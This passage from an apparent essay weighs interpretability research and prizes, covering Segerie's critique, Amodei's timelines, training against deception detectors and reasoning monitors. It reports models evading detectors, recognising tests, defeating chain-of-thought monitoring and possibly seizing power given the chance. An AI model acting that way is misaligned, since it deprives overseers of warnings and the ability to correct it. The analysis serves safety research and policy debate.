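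It is also training against a detector, so the model could lower the feature's activity while still guessing, by representing its uncertainty in some other way. Whether that is acceptable depends on what else the developer can check. Developers can look up whether the answers are true, so they would notice if the feature's activity fell and the false statements continued. They have no such check for a model that would misbehave only once it had the chance, and the detector might have been their only warning of that.

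Safety researchers disagree about how far to use interpretability in training. One commenter on Segerie's post thought interpretability would be very useful for understanding how models think, but was not optimistic about training against it. A supporter of Goodfire's approach could reply that all training changes a model's internals, and that it is better to change them deliberately. A reasonable compromise would be to train on features for errors that people can verify and keep deception detectors out of training. But features overlap, and nobody has shown that training on the error features would leave the deception detectors intact.

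Interpretability's effect on capabilities also matters for what a prize should require. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, has encouraged interpretability researchers to keep their work private when it could significantly advance AI capabilities, in a passage that Segerie quotes. Soares accepted that publishing might also improve the odds of a good outcome, but suspected that it didn't. Prize organisers usually want results published, and the White-Box Estimation Challenge required winners to release their code. A funder who shared Soares's worry could have a jury examine dangerous results in private, but this would lose much of what made interpretability attractive for prizes, because other researchers couldn't check the results.

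### Segerie's case against interpretability

Though he also raises the risk to capabilities as a small part of his argument, Segerie argues mainly that some other method would probably work better than interpretability for almost any safety purpose. He wrote in August 2023 that if DeepMind announced it had discovered a deceptive language model, it would most likely have found the deception by ordinary prompting. The auditing games held since then mostly support him. In AuditBench, the best of the original tools only generated varied prompts.

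He is especially critical of the plan to list all of a model's features and look for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a model that would try to shoot somebody or to one that recognises weapons in photographs. A model's awareness of its own situation probably combines many ordinary features, such as the date, its location and what its users need, and removing them would make it less useful. He also quotes the researcher Evan Hubinger, who points out that a model may contain no plan for researchers to find. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan to do so, but it might still seize power if it could.

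This is a strong objection to searching for plans, but researchers might still be able to find the dispositions that would produce them. They might create the opportunity artificially and watch the model's activations. The model could recognise the test, but an interpretability tool might at least reveal that it had. Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders in this way, although finding that a model suspects a test doesn't show what it would do if it didn't suspect one.

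Segerie preferred reading what models write as they reason to interpretability. He expected the first systems as capable as people to need written reasoning for any serious plan, and gave about a 60% chance to a set of hypotheses under which people could largely follow it. Three years later, Google calls this kind of monitoring one of its most effective techniques. But thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat it when it has a reason to, with some loss of performance on hard tasks, and newer Claude models can do more without writing anything down. The case for interpretability gets stronger as this monitoring becomes less effective. In a 2023 reply to Segerie's post, one critic argued that a model could deceive people without writing out the deception in readable form, and that the other ways of preventing deception looked even harder than interpretability.

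Even perfect interpretability would leave many dangers. Segerie observes that physicists understand nuclear weapons completely, yet the weapons are still dangerous. By his count, at least half of the risks on one well-known list don't directly involve deception or interpretability. People can misuse an AI that does exactly what they ask, and companies can release one they know to be unsafe. He would rather see more work on regulation, coordination between developers, and slowing AI down until people are ready for it.

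Segerie's most useful evidence for a prize funder may be about what newcomers already choose to work on. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, were about interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many people as its other hackathons. If beginners already prefer interpretability, a large prize could draw them away from work that needs them more. A person who had run ARENA objected in a comment on Segerie's post that the projects were meant to teach engineering and did not show what people would do afterwards. A funder could ask entrants what they would otherwise have done, to find out how many the prize had drawn from other AI safety work.

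The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with Segerie, though he accepted that the figures showed junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight. Like the commenter who cited Newton and Darwin, he argued that people can rarely foresee the uses of a major discovery. Segerie replied that this argument would justify any research, and he has a point, because it supports the theoretical study of deep learning just as well.

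More specific answers are more convincing. In reply to Segerie, a Google DeepMind researcher described interpretability as a bet on creating tools that others could use to build or improve alignment techniques. Another commenter argued that it could settle disputes that currently lead to different safety plans. For example, many people thought that the models of 2023 were not deceptive, but they disagreed about why. If the models were just too weak, stronger ones might be deceptive, but if the reason was how developers trained them, keeping that method might prevent the problem. Experiments on behaviour can help decide between such explanations, but seeing what the model computes would provide far more information.

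*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a response to Segerie, accepts that he has three valid general reasons for doubt, but argues that to dismiss the field he would have to show that interpretability makes no noticeable difference in the vast majority of plausible futures. A billion dollars could be well spent if it had even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe, unless the same money would do more elsewhere. Segerie asserts that it would, but acknowledges that his post contains little argument for the alternatives.

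He later reviewed his own post and wrote that some of its claims were now incorrect. Sparse autoencoders and representation engineering had made him more optimistic about what interpretability could achieve, though he stood by his view of the field's priorities. Sparse autoencoders have performed poorly in practical tests, which weakens one of his reasons for changing his mind.

The dispute has since shifted to how interpretability research should be judged. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues share the concern that much of this research has had little practical effect, and they propose judging it by whether its results lead to concrete decisions outside the field. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that such a test can drive out the research it is meant to improve. Prompting avoids the extra work that interpretability methods require and will often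 beat them in the short run. Researchers then keep the methods that currently beat prompting, whether or not those methods help anyone understand the model.

Whether a prize should pay only for methods that beat the simple alternatives depends on its purpose. It should if the funder needs a working monitor next year. But a funder who wants to understand a future model that can defeat those alternatives may have to pay for methods that perform worse than them now, and so can't rely on the comparison to choose a winner.

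### Amodei's race

Amodei and Segerie agree that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to understand it, but they differ most over whether anyone can slow it down. Segerie would like to wait a couple of decades before trying to build and align very powerful systems. Amodei thinks people can influence how AI progresses but can't stop it, so he wants interpretability to catch up. He thinks every advance in interpretability helps because it lets developers diagnose a few more problems.

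His dates show how difficult this is. In April 2025 he wrote that he would "bet strongly" on a reliable scan for advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. To gain time, he wanted the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, so that democratic countries could spend part of a one- or two-year lead on interpretability. Even a two-year delay from 2027 would end in 2029, before the earliest date he gave for the scan, so interpretability research would also have to speed up.

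A prize might help with that, but it would have to work quickly. Announcing it, attracting physicists and teaching them the subject could easily take two years before they produced anything useful. Existing teams can start sooner. Amodei set Anthropic a goal of interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but in December 2026 Anthropic's monitors still fell short of that goal.
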